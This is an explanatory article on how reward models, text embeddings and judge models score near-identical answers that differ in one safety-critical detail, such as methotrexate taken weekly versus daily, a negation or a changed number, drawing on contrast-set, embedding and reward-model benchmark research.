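# Near-Identical Responses That Differ in One Safety-Critical Detail: How Reward Models, Embeddings and Judge Models Handle Them

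## What are minimal pairs, and why test with them?

A minimal pair is two texts that are the same except for one small edit. Linguists first used the term for two words that differ by a single sound, such as "bat" and "pat". Researchers in language technology later extended the term to sentences, and then to whole answers written by language models. They use these pairs to test the software that scores those answers. If two answers differ by only one word, and that word makes one of them dangerous, their scores should differ.

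Methotrexate, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis and some cancers, supplies a real case. Suppose someone with arthritis asks a chatbot how much to take, and two answers are on offer:

- "The usual starting dose is 7.5 mg by mouth once weekly."
- "The usual starting dose is 7.5 mg by mouth once daily."

The weekly answer is correct, according to *METHOTREXATE tablets, for oral use*, the prescribing label from the FDA, the US regulator, and the daily answer can kill. The FDA revised the label's boxed warning in May 2026, and it now lists deaths among people who took the tablets daily by mistake. *Even Low-Dose Methotrexate Can Cause Harm or Death If Taken Daily* (2024), a notice for patients, describes an elderly woman whose doctor prescribed 15 mg a week but whose pharmacy labelled it for daily use. She finished a three-month supply within three weeks and needed several weeks of hospital treatment.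 The Sentinel Initiative's *Methotrexate, Oral & Wrong Frequency Dosing Errors* reports that a check of patient charts at one large Californian health provider found a wrong-frequency dosing rate of 0.4%. The EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, records that overdose reports continued in Europe despite earlier precautions and that Spain called for a formal review in 2018.

Whether "daily" is an error depends on the question. *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020), from Britain's medicines regulator, explains that cancer regimens vary and can require methotrexate every day, so "daily" may be correct if the question is about one of those cancers instead of arthritis. A scoring tool therefore has to consider the question along with the answer. It also needs some medical knowledge, because the two answers match in length, tone and grammar.

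A critical edit is a small edit, like this one, that changes which answer is correct or safe. A neutral edit, such as replacing "by mouth" with "orally", changes the wording without affecting correctness or safety.

### The tools that score text

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach language models which answers people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic process. Engineers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model to predict them. Finally, the first model writes answers, the second scores them, and the engineers adjust the first to make high-scoring answers more likely. The preferences are collected as **preference pairs**. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen (better) and one labelled rejected (worse), as the arthritis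 question with its weekly and daily answers would be. These labels carry very little information. Lambert notes that even when annotators grade answers on a scale, the most common practice is to reduce the grades to chosen and rejected, so an answer with a fatal dose can get the same label as one with a clumsy sentence.

The **reward model** is the second model in that pipeline. Engineers usually make one by adding a small layer to a language model. The language model processes the prompt and answer together, from left to right, and the added layer turns the model's internal state at the last position into a single score. Reward models guide training, and systems also use them to pick the best of several drafts when answering a user.

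The usual training rule goes back to Bradley and Terry, who published a statistical model of paired comparisons in 1952. Call the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one the margin. The rule converts the margin into a probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer:

P(chosen preferred) = sigmoid(margin) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

Suppose a reward model gives the weekly answer 2.1 and the daily answer 1.6. The margin is 0.5 and the probability comes to about 0.62. Training then minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the human choice a low probability:

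loss = −log(sigmoid(margin))

With a margin of 0.5, the loss is about 0.47. If the two answers had received equal scores, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. A margin of 3 would reduce the loss to 0.05. Some developers have tried to put the strength of a preference back into this formula. Meta's Llama 2 team required a wider margin where annotators had seen a bigger gap in quality, but the Llama 3 team dropped the extra term after its benefits diminished. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same kind of pairs, without a separate reward model.

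Only the difference between the scores enters the rule, so adding ten points to both answers changes nothing. That makes a minimal pair a clean test of a reward model, because the two inputs are identical outside the edit and any nonzero margin must come from the edit. A single pair cannot rule out a bad reason for the margin, however. The model may favour "weekly" because the word appeared more often in chosen answers, whatever the drug. Accuracy, the usual summary of such tests, counts the pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher, so it treats a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 3.

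A **text embedding** is a list of numbers, a vector, that stands for a text. The program that computes it, a sentence encoder, places related texts close together. Search systems use embeddings to fetch passages that bear on a query. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, point to a use closer to grading: researchers who alter a sentence in order to fool a model often rely on an encoder to confirm that the altered sentence still means the same. Developers can also grade an answer by its closeness to a reference answer, or use closeness to weed near-duplicates out of training data. The standard measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

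cosine(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The numerator is the sum of the vectors' entry-by-entry products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), that gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so a low value can show that the weekly and daily answers are far apart, but not which one to choose. Such a pair also has no single correct value. Chiang and colleagues observe that a sentence and its negation count as different when the task is to find paraphrases, while a search engine might reasonably treat them as similar because both concern the same subject.

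A **judge model** is a general language model prompted to grade or compare answers, sometimes with a rubric (a written list of criteria). Lambert reprints a well-known judging prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. Under this prompt, the judge must compare two answers impartially, explain the comparison briefly, and choose one answer or declare a tie. It must consider six qualities: accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. The prompt contains no instruction to treat a dangerous error as decisive, and the two methotrexate answers are equal on almost all of these qualities.

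Researchers first used judge models to grade finished systems and now also use them in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward came from judges that the researchers had fine-tuned, over about 117,000 user instructions. They averaged all the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, so a judge that puts 70% on a grade of 8 and 30% on a 6 awards 7.4. This finer scale matters for near-identical answers, which can share the same most likely grade but differ in the average. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes generative reward models, a hybrid of judge and reward model that writes out an assessment before stating a preference, whereas an ordinary reward model produces only a score.

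### Contrast sets

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data, so it contains the same accidental patterns. A model can learn those patterns instead of the intended skill, and the test will not reveal it. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide how the second sentence relates to the first. In both the training set and the test set, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" often appear in contradictions but almost never in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever "cat" appears will therefore get some test pairs right without comparing the sentences. The same model would wrongly answer "contradiction" for "A tabby is lying on the rug" followed by "A cat is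 lying on the rug".

The proposed remedy is the contrast set. Experts take a test item, called the pivot, and make small edits to it that usually change the correct label. If every possible input is a point in space, the true boundary lies wherever the correct label changes, and the model has its own boundary. On scattered test items, a crude boundary can look as good as the true one. Testing points close together on both sides of the true boundary shows whether the model's boundary is in the right place. Formally, a contrast set is any sample of inputs x′ whose distance from the pivot x is below some small limit ε. No formula for the distance between sentences worked well for this purpose, so the experts judged for themselves which changes counted as small.

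Gardner and colleagues also introduced a stricter metric called consistency. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every item right, and their reported figures include the original as one of the items. If an edit reverses a yes-or-no answer, a model that ignores the edit and gives both members of the pair the same label will get one of them right. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing would average, but its consistency is 0%, while random guessing would average 25%.

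The researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets, covering tasks from film reviews to questions about pairs of photographs, and tested one model on each that was at or near the best available at the time. Scores fell on all ten, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. Consistency ranged from 8.0% to 78.8%. The scores might have fallen because the new questions were harder or sloppier, so the researchers took the tests themselves on four of the datasets, excluding whoever had written the edits.

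| Dataset and task | Model, original → edited | Model, consistency | People, original → edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | 93.8 → 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 → 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (does a statement support a claim?) | 90.3 → 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 → 90.3 |
| Quoref (whom does a passage refer to?) | 70.5 → 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 → 88.4 |
| ROPES (apply a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 → 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 → 73.0 |

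People scored slightly lower on the edited items, with the largest drop on Quoref, and the models' scores fell further than people's in every row. These models date from 2020 or earlier, so the figures don't show what current systems can do, but the same method can be used to test them.

The most telling failure came from a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. On a standard benchmark it attached 95.7% of words correctly. The experts then gave it sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders", along with edited versions such as "They demanded talks with great urgency". In the original, "with" belongs to "talks"; after the edit it belongs to "demanded". The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of such sets. Gardner and colleagues concluded that, for any given verb and noun, the parser tended to attach "with" to the same one and almost never changed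 its choice because of the words that followed. Ordinary test sentences seldom come in pairs like this, so a high average score could hide the fault.

For most of these sets, an expert took one to three minutes per edit, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand examples, although the parsing examples took about fifteen minutes each. The researchers wrote the edits without using models, to avoid tailoring them to one system's weaknesses. Failure on a contrast set proves that a model's boundary is wrong near that item, but success doesn't prove that the boundary is right, because the model could still fail on edits that nobody tried. Adding edited examples with their new labels to the training data is a separate practice called counterfactual augmentation.

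Tests of reward models can have the same kind of gap as SNLI. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-BENCH* that many of these tests compare an answer from a strong language model with one from a weaker model. The stronger model's answer tends to be more accurate, but it also has its own style, so a reward model can pick the better answer by style alone. Standard tests of sentence encoders have a related problem because their sentence pairs share too few words. On a common measure of word overlap that runs to 100, Chiang and colleagues found averages of 56 and 61 for two popular benchmarks, compared with 93 for their own minimal pairs.

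### Which edits should move the score

A tool's score should change under critical edits and stay the same under neutral ones, and success at one is no evidence of success at the other. Chiang and colleagues start from sentences such as "And that is why it is (or was) illegal". Replacing the last word with "legal" reverses the meaning, while replacing it with "illegitimate" or misspelling it leaves a human reader with much the same message. If the test contained only reversals, a tool that lowered its score for all of these edits would appear to detect changes in meaning.

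The two kinds of error can also combine. Suppose a reward model scores the weekly answer 0.5 higher than the daily one, and adds 0.8 for neat formatting over plain text. If the effects simply add, a neatly formatted daily answer beats a plain weekly one by 0.3, and the predicted probability that people prefer the safe answer is only 0.43. The model still gets the methotrexate pair right whenever both answers have the same layout, because it does respond to the critical edit, though less than to the neutral change in formatting. Researchers test for this oversensitivity to neutral edits with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to trick a model into changing its decision while the correct answer stays the same. Contrast sets mostly test for the reverse, a decision that stays the same when the correct answer has changed.

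The size of an edit also has little to do with how much it changes the meaning or how much harm could follow. Rewriting "once weekly" as "one time in every seven days" replaces every word but changes neither the meaning nor the risk. Liu and colleagues describe an answer about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in quantum physics, in which changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer false. A student might lose a mark for that error. In a methotrexate prescription, changing "weekly" to "daily" raises the total weekly dose from 7.5 to 52.5 mg.

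Changes to a single number in the same sentence can also differ widely in severity. Raising the starting dose from 7.5 to 10 mg a week contradicts the label, but doctors do increase the dose in stages, and 10 mg is well below 20 mg a week, the level above which the FDA warns of a greater risk of serious reactions. Dropping the decimal point is a smaller edit, but it gives 75 mg, a tenfold overdose. The severity of an error also depends on more than the amount of drug. For mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma of the skin, the same label recommends 25 to 75 mg once a week. That range includes 52.5 mg, the total an arthritis patient would take in a week by mistakenly taking the 7.5 mg dose every day.

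## Do text embeddings register a changed number or a negation?

Changing a number or adding or removing a "not" shifts most text embeddings, but often by less than a harmless rewording does. The reason is partly simple arithmetic and partly how developers train sentence encoders.

### One token among fifty

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each one. A common way to get a single vector for the whole text is to average them. Suppose that every token vector has length 1 and that any two different ones are orthogonal (at right angles), which makes their dot product 0. Take a text of n tokens and replace one. The old and new averages still share n − 1 tokens, so their dot product is (n − 1)/n². Each average has length 1/√n, so the product of the lengths is 1/n, and dividing gives

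cosine = (n − 1) / n

The cosine is 0.98 for a 50-token text and 0.995 for a 200-token text, regardless of which token changes. Replacing "weekly" with "daily" lowers it exactly as much as replacing "usual" with "typical". Adding a word lowers it even less. Inserting "not" into a 50-token text gives a cosine of √(50/51), or about 0.99, while a faithful paraphrase of the same length that keeps only half of the tokens gets 0.5. An average also ignores word order, so "stop the aspirin and continue the warfarin" has a cosine of exactly 1 with "stop the warfarin and continue the aspirin".

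Some older embeddings behave much like this. Chiang and colleagues averaged word vectors from GloVe, which gives a word the same vector wherever it appears. With these averages, sentences were very close to their negations, much closer than to versions with one word replaced by a synonym or an antonym.

Modern encoders differ from the calculation in two ways, which have opposite effects on the cosine. They compute each token's vector from the whole text, so a "not" can also alter the vectors of the words around it and shift the average by more than one fiftieth. Their token vectors are also far from orthogonal, which raises the cosine. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, examined four encoders of the BERT family, an early and influential line of such models, and found that tokens in the same sentence tend to have similar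 vectors. If any two token vectors had a cosine of 0.5, replacing one token in 50 would give a cosine of 0.9996 between the averages.

Some encoders use the vector of a special marker at the start of the text instead of an average. Nastase and Merlo found that in two of the four models, this vector was almost orthogonal to the average for the same sentence. Yet simple classifiers performed about equally well with either vector on a benchmark of 216 tasks, most of them linguistic. Two vectors can therefore hold much the same information even when their cosine similarity is near 0, which is usually taken to mean that they have little in common.

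### What the training pairs reward

Developers usually train sentence encoders by contrastive learning. Each training example is a pair of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, and training makes the pair more similar than mismatched texts:

loss = −log[ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity of the matching pair, each s⁻ is the similarity to a mismatched text, and τ is a constant that sets how heavily the closest mismatches count. The mismatched texts mostly come from other examples in the same batch. For a question about methotrexate, they might be about football or mortgages, and an encoder can separate those from the matching text by subject alone. The difference between "weekly" and "daily" has almost no effect on the loss unless the batch contains a mismatched text that differs in that word. Researchers call such a close mismatch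 a hard negative.

HEROS, the 2023 test by Chiang and colleagues, shows how much the choice of pairs matters. The researchers took 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments and made six altered versions of each. Four versions replace one word with a synonym, an antonym, a typo or another word that fits the gap, and two negate the sentence, each in a different place. The researchers compared the average similarity that about 60 encoders gave each kind of edit, after correcting for the similarity each encoder gives random sentence pairs.

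Encoders trained only on questions and answers barely responded to negation. The researchers attribute this to training, which draws answers towards the question they reply to, even opposite answers such as "Yes, you can take it with food" and "No, you can't take it with food." The same encoders were too sensitive to typos, which lowered the similarity more than synonyms did.

By contrast, most encoders trained on paraphrase collections responded strongly to both negations and antonyms. Those collections included natural language inference data, which consists of labelled sentence pairs like those in SNLI, and contradictions served as hard negatives in training. The one exception was a very small model, which the researchers suspect lacked the capacity.

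A third group of encoders, trained on all the available data (1.17 billion pairs from 32 datasets), again lacked this sensitivity. Most of them rated a sentence as closer to its negation than to a version with one word replaced by a synonym. Inference data made up only 0.24% of the training pairs, or about 2.8 million.

The pattern held for encoders trained without labelled pairs. They were mostly insensitive to negation, and further training on inference data made them sensitive to it while also raising the similarity they gave to synonyms. The same model could gain or lose the distinction depending on which texts were treated as mismatched in training, so the architecture was not the main obstacle. Standard similarity benchmarks did not reveal these differences. Two encoders that scored 81.07 and 81.12 on them gave opposite results on negation.

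Biomedical researchers had seen similar results before HEROS, which covers encoders from 2023 and earlier. Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested six models in *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* and found that all six gave negated and antonym pairs a higher average similarity than pairs that experts considered equivalent. The sample included only 13 negated pairs and 7 antonym pairs.

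### Changed numbers

HEROS contains no test of numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called EmbedNum-1K, with 1,000 questions about finance. Each question comes with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the correct answer gives Alice a 20% stake and the wrong one gives her 5%. An encoder succeeds if the question's vector has a higher cosine similarity with the correct answer's vector than with the wrong one's. Because the question determines which answer should be closer, the test works even though a minimal pair has no single correct similarity.

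The 13 encoders were right 54% of the time on average, and guessing would give 50%. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the smaller BERT-style ones. Accuracy varied more with the number's format, averaging 62% for decimals such as 0.8 but exactly 50% for four-digit whole numbers. The best result for any encoder in any format was 74%. An encoder with extra training on financial text showed no clear advantage over the model it came from.

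Tokenization may explain some of the difference between formats. An encoder's tokenizer often splits a long or unusual number into pieces, such as "1", a comma and "100" for "1,100", and these pieces do not represent the size of the full number. Writing numbers out as words avoids this, but it helped most encoders only a little.

Accuracy was also markedly higher when the question called for a value above a threshold than when it called for one below. A bias towards larger numbers would have that effect. An encoder that always placed the larger number closer to the question would get every "above" question right and every "below" question wrong, scoring 50% overall because the set contains equal numbers of each. In a search for safe doses, such a bias would favour the larger dose whatever the question.

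The surrounding words made a changed number harder to detect, as the averaging calculation would suggest. Deng and colleagues wrote a sentence about a shareholder's stake, filled in every number from 1 to 1,000, and compared neighbouring versions using one of the strongest encoders. Nearly all of the cosines were close to 1, while those between the bare numbers were lower. Accuracy generally rose when the researchers removed the financial context, so that a question about stocks and their price-to-earnings ratios simply asked which number was above 200, and the answers were bare numbers.

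Newer encoders still have this problem. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compares the similarity that 24 models assign to pairs of numbers with how many characters and tokens the numbers share and how close they are in value. For 19 of the models, similarity followed the written form more closely than the value. A dose of 7.5 mg and a tenfold overdose of 75 mg contain the same digits in the same order, while 9.9 and 10 are close in value but share no digits.

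### Negation in newer encoders

Since HEROS, developers have moved to general-purpose encoders, which are trained on a wide mixture of data and used for search, classification and comparison. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested whether they handle negation any better. One test sentence was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People had rated it almost equivalent to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. The encoder bge-base gave the original sentence a cosine similarity of 0.88 with this paraphrase and 0.96 with its negation. Eight of nine encoders placed the negation closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally.

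That example is worse than average. Across sentence pairs that people had rated 0.8 or higher, eight general-purpose encoders placed the paraphrase closer in 77% of cases. Cao also used a harder test with three candidates for each sentence. It combines negations with antonyms, so "not illegal" has to match "legal". General-purpose encoders averaged 59%, compared with 33% for guessing. Two older encoders scored 32% and 36%, while one built on a 7-billion-parameter language model reached 82%.

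However, comparing a negation with a paraphrase is less fair than it looks, because a negation keeps almost every word of the original while a paraphrase replaces many of them. If an encoder responds to both wording and meaning, the difference in wording can outweigh the difference in meaning, and the encoder will seem not to register negation at all. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this imbalance in a set of short instructions by dividing the number of tokens two texts share by the number of distinct tokens across the two. Reversed instructions had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, compared with only 0.06 for faithful rewrites.

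Frias then wrote four variants of each instruction, with a faithful version and a reversal at both high and low overlap. Nine encoder set-ups were tested on two tasks and measured by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful version scores higher than a randomly chosen reversal. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means that every reversal scored higher than every faithful version. When high-overlap reversals were compared with low-overlap faithful versions, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 cases. When overlap was balanced, the same set-ups ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. The two strongest encoders scored between 0.79 and 0.90 when both the faithful versions and the reversals had high overlap.

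Some current encoders do register a reversal, and some of the evidence that they cannot comes from lopsided tests. The numbers are small, with ten pairs in each category and one person's labels. HEROS is less lopsided because all of its edits change about one word. The balanced test shows only what an encoder can do. In ordinary use, people do reverse an instruction by changing a word and do agree with it in their own words, so a working system has to handle the lopsided comparison.

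### Absent, or present but outweighed?

If a vector encodes a "not" but cosine similarity gives it little weight, a different calculation on the same vector might be enough to detect it. Only a different encoder could help if the vector doesn't encode the "not" at all.

Cosine adds up contributions from the whole vector, so a small component has little influence however clear it is. Imagine that 4% of a vector's squared length lies along a direction that stands for whether a statement is positive or negative. Reversing that component and leaving everything else alone gives a cosine of 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92. A classifier that used only this direction would separate the two texts every time. (A reward model learns its own weights for the vector behind its score, so a high cosine alone does not show that two answers will score alike.)

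Real encoders show roughly this pattern for sentiment (whether a text is favourable or unfavourable). *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) examines eleven encoders released between 2021 and 2026. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the finished vectors, recovered sentiment well from every encoder, but searching by cosine similarity did not bring texts of the same sentiment together. In the four encoders with published figures, sentiment accounted for between 2.4% and 6.7% of the variation among vectors. The share was lower in a model with 4 billion parameters than in one with 0.6 billion, so larger encoders may not fix the problem. The paper calls the signal "dilute, not hidden". These results are only indirect evidence about negation, because a negated sentence can be favourable, as in "the tumour has not spread".

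The most detailed evidence on negation comes from encoders that place images and texts in the same space. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, studied CLIP, a widely used encoder of this kind, which ranks images by their similarity to a written query. Queries of the form "a dog" and "no dog" produced almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.94. For the negated query, an image without the object outscored an image with it only about 12% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, because mentioning an object raises the scores of images that contain it.

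The researchers then split the query's vector t into two parts. One part, t_span, lies along the vectors for the objects that the query mentions. The remainder, t_⊥, is orthogonal to those vectors and contains whatever "no" contributes. They recombined the two with an adjustable weight:

t_λ = t_span + λ t_⊥

Setting λ to 1 gives back the original vector. Increasing λ raised the success rate for simple negation from 12% to 66%. Since this procedure adds no new information, the negation must already have been in the vector. The same procedure failed for "neither A nor B", where the remainder was outweighed and also pointed the wrong way. By itself, it ranked images correctly only 17% of the time, so there was no usable signal to amplify.

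Five versions of CLIP with extra training, most of them aimed at negation, still scored between 9% and 19% on the "no" queries. The researchers got 89% with a much simpler change, which was to use the encoder to estimate the probability p that the object is present and then compute 1 − p outside the encoder.

Audio encoders show a related weakness. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports that negating a description moves its vector less than replacing one sound with another. In the encoders it covers, a negated description was on average slightly closer to the positive version than to a paraphrase of itself. Tools that grade generated images are affected too. In *NegT2IBench* (2026), six similarity and reward scores had rank agreements of 20 to 49, on a scale from −100 to 100, for prompts with one positive requirement, and −22 to 21 for prompts with one negated requirement.

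All of this evidence about images and sound comes from encoders that match text with something else, and text-only encoders might differ. But Cao's repair for text encoders rests on the same idea and works fairly well. It leaves the encoder as it is and adds a small adapter that changes how much each entry of the vector counts. The adapter needs sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and a negation. For each entry k, Cao calculates how much that entry adds to the original's similarity with the paraphrase, subtracts what it adds to the similarity with the negation, and averages the result over all the sets. Call this average v_k, rescaled so that the largest is 1. The entry's weight is then

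w_k = e^(a·v_k) / Σ e^(a·v_i)

where the sum runs over all the entries and a controls how strongly the weights favour the useful ones. With 200 training examples, average accuracy on the three-candidate test rose from 59.2% to 73.7%. Going from 500 examples to 1,000 made no significant difference.

The gain was much smaller when the weights came from a different kind of negation. Weights learned from simple "not" sentences raised accuracy on the harder test by only about 2 points. They also lowered the correlation between cosine similarity and human similarity ratings on ordinary sentence pairs by about 1 point. Cao therefore recommends using the weights only for tasks in which negation matters and keeping the original vectors for everything else. That works when a developer knows in advance whether negation matters for the task.

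Another option is to retrain the encoder on its own mistakes. In *RePair*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take a wrong result that an image-text encoder ranked near the top, have another model correct the one detail that makes it wrong, and train the encoder on both versions together. With 107,000 such examples, this improved search more than rival methods that used larger amounts of artificial data. The improvement was in general search accuracy, so it does not contradict Alshehri and colleagues' finding that extra training left negation unsolved.

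### Systems that act on similarity

A good reply to much of this evidence is that encoders are supposed to work this way. Someone who searches for "taking methotrexate daily" should find the page that warns against it. If the word "not" moved that page's embedding far from the query's, the search would be worse and possibly more dangerous. Cao also warns that retraining an encoder to respond to negation could make it worse at representing topic.

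The reply holds as long as something else reads the results and decides what they mean. Many systems skip that step and let the similarity score make the decision. Frias collected the cut-offs that several such tools use by default, including two from LlamaIndex and LangChain, popular toolkits for building applications on language models:

| Tool | Cosine cut-off | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
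| LlamaIndex answer evaluator | 0.8 | The tool marks the answer correct |
| LangChain redundancy filter | 0.95 | The tool drops a document as a duplicate |
| A cache of earlier answers | 0.8 | The system reuses a stored answer |
| A "drift guard" in one working product | 0.6 | The system accepts a rewritten instruction |

Grading against a reference answer is the use of embeddings closest to medical safety. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, tested how well 15 language models could extract facts from pathology and radiology reports. To score free-text answers, they compared three encoders, looking for one that would recognise a correct answer in different words. The first two are general encoders, and the third has extra training on medical text.

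| Reference and answer | MiniLM | MPNet | Medical encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No evidence of tumour" / "Evidence of tumour" | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| "History of diabetes" / "No history of diabetes" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| "Heart attack" / "Myocardial infarction" | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| "GIST" / "Gastro-intestinal stromal tumour" | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| "Liver metastases" / "Metastatic lesion in liver" | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
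| "Bladder" / "Head-and-neck" | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

The researchers chose the medical encoder because it handled medical vocabulary better, even though it gave the opposite findings about a tumour the highest similarity of the three. It matched abbreviations and synonyms that the other two missed, and it linked Dutch and Czech terms to English ones. The choice did less harm than you might expect from the first row, because the study used cosine only for free-text fields, such as the type of disease or the location of a tumour. For yes-or-no fields, such as whether a tumour was present, it compared categories directly. The researchers also warned about the tumour example and recommended rule-based categories wherever negation or uncertainty matters.

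The last row matters for the fields that they did score by cosine, because an answer that puts a tumour in the head and neck instead of the bladder would still earn 0.77 out of 1. A high average can therefore hide serious errors. A cut-off would not help. With the medical encoder and LlamaIndex's default of 0.8, a grader would accept "Evidence of tumour" in place of "No evidence of tumour" and reject "Metastatic lesion in liver" in place of "Liver metastases". When Frias ran the LlamaIndex evaluator on the balanced set of instructions, it accepted 42.5% to 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder.

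Removing duplicates carries a different risk, because the error leaves no trace. LangChain's filter is meant for documents that a search has returned. In Frias's tests, it dropped the document that disagreed between 20% and 90% of the time, and whatever read the remaining documents would have had no sign of a conflict. Developers who apply the same rule to training data could lose exactly the examples that teach a model to tell "weekly" from "daily". A contrast set or a batch of counterfactual examples consists of near-duplicates by design. (CHES, a similarity score that researchers use to filter preference pairs, works on a model's internal states instead of on text embeddings.)

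A cache saves money by reusing an earlier answer when a new question looks similar enough. The question "What is the usual methotrexate dose for rheumatoid arthritis?" and the same question about mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma, share most of their words and their subject, and could easily pass a similarity cut-off of 0.8. But the recommended weekly dose for the lymphoma starts at 25 mg, more than three times the usual starting dose for arthritis. The critical difference here is in the question, and the stored answer may be correct for the person who first asked.

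The drift guard is the clearest failure in Frias's audit. It was meant to flag rewritten instructions that no longer meant the same as the original. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them. One changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and scored 0.96. The lowest score among the 56 was 0.83, well above the cut-off of 0.6. The guard also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, so it approved every rewrite it was given.

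Even the best cut-off for the similarity score, chosen with the correct answers known, gave a balanced accuracy of less than 0.58. Approving everything would score 0.5. The ranking was least accurate for rewrites that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity, and these usually scored higher than faithful rewrites. For plain negations, the ranking was close to chance.

Frias tested some obvious repairs on two sets of the drift guard's rewrites, the second from a separate writing session. Switching to the encoder that had done best in the balanced test gave a balanced accuracy of 0.43 on the second set. Another repair used word overlap as well as cosine, with settings fitted to the balanced instructions. Its balanced accuracy was 0.75 on the first set but 0.53 on the second, because the relation between wording and meaning had changed between the sets. A team that checked this repair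 only on its own examples would have thought it worked. The toolkits' own tests would not have exposed the problem either. Frias examined four sets of them and found no case in which two texts share their wording but differ in meaning.

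## Do reward models score the correct version higher?

Reward models usually score the correct version higher. On RM-Bench, a widely used test, the best reward model of 2024 scored the correct answer higher in 75% of pairs where both answers had the same style, and a model released in 2025 reached 95%. However, the difference in scores can be tiny, and a wrong answer can score higher than the correct one if it is longer or better formatted.

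### A lead of one hundredth

Liu and colleagues, who built RM-Bench, illustrate the problem with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. They scored the answers with URM-LLaMa-3-8B, which ranked ninth of the 36 reward models in their full results.

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence explaining that the cat illustrates quantum superposition | Yes | 4.48 |
| The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | No | 4.47 |
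| The wrong sentence plus a closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | No | 4.66 |

The correct answer scores 0.01 higher than the version with one word changed to make it wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that margin gives a 50.2% probability that a person would prefer the correct answer. Against the longer wrong answer, the correct answer scores 0.18 lower, and the probability falls to 45.5%. The extra clause in the longer answer doesn't correct the physics error, but it raises the score by 0.19, which is 19 times as much as using the correct term does.

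How much harm this does depends on how a system uses the scores. A chatbot that picks the highest-scoring draft would choose correctly between the first two answers, because any lead is enough, but wrongly among all three. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, takes several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average score from each one and divides by the standard deviation. The correct answer gets −0.65, the short wrong one −0.76 and the long wrong one 1.41. Training makes answers with negative values less likely and those with positive values more likely, so the language model would learn to avoid the correct answer almost as strongly as the short wrong one, and to write the long wrong one more often.

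### How RM-Bench builds its pairs

RM-Bench covers chat, maths, code and safety. For the chat pairs, Liu and colleagues took questions from AlpacaEval, a public collection of chatbot prompts, and kept only those that depended on facts about the world. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the correct answers, and the researchers prompted a model to insert errors into them. Human annotators then checked that each original was accurate and that each altered version contained an error. The researchers dropped the question if either check failed.

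For the maths and code pairs, GPT-4o instead attempted each problem several times, with enough randomness for the attempts to differ. The researchers checked the maths against known answers and the code with automatic tests, then paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one. One coding problem is to write a function that rounds to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded away from zero, so 14.5 becomes 15. The incorrect program uses Python's built-in rounding, which turns 14.5 into 14, while the correct one handles halves separately. Each safety pair contains a refusal and an answer that complies, so the two differ by much more than one detail.

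GPT-4o tends to write detailed answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold type and lists. The researchers had it remove the formatting to produce a plain version, and then summarise the plain version to produce a concise one. Each correct and each incorrect answer therefore exists in three styles. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons per item, which fall into three levels of difficulty:

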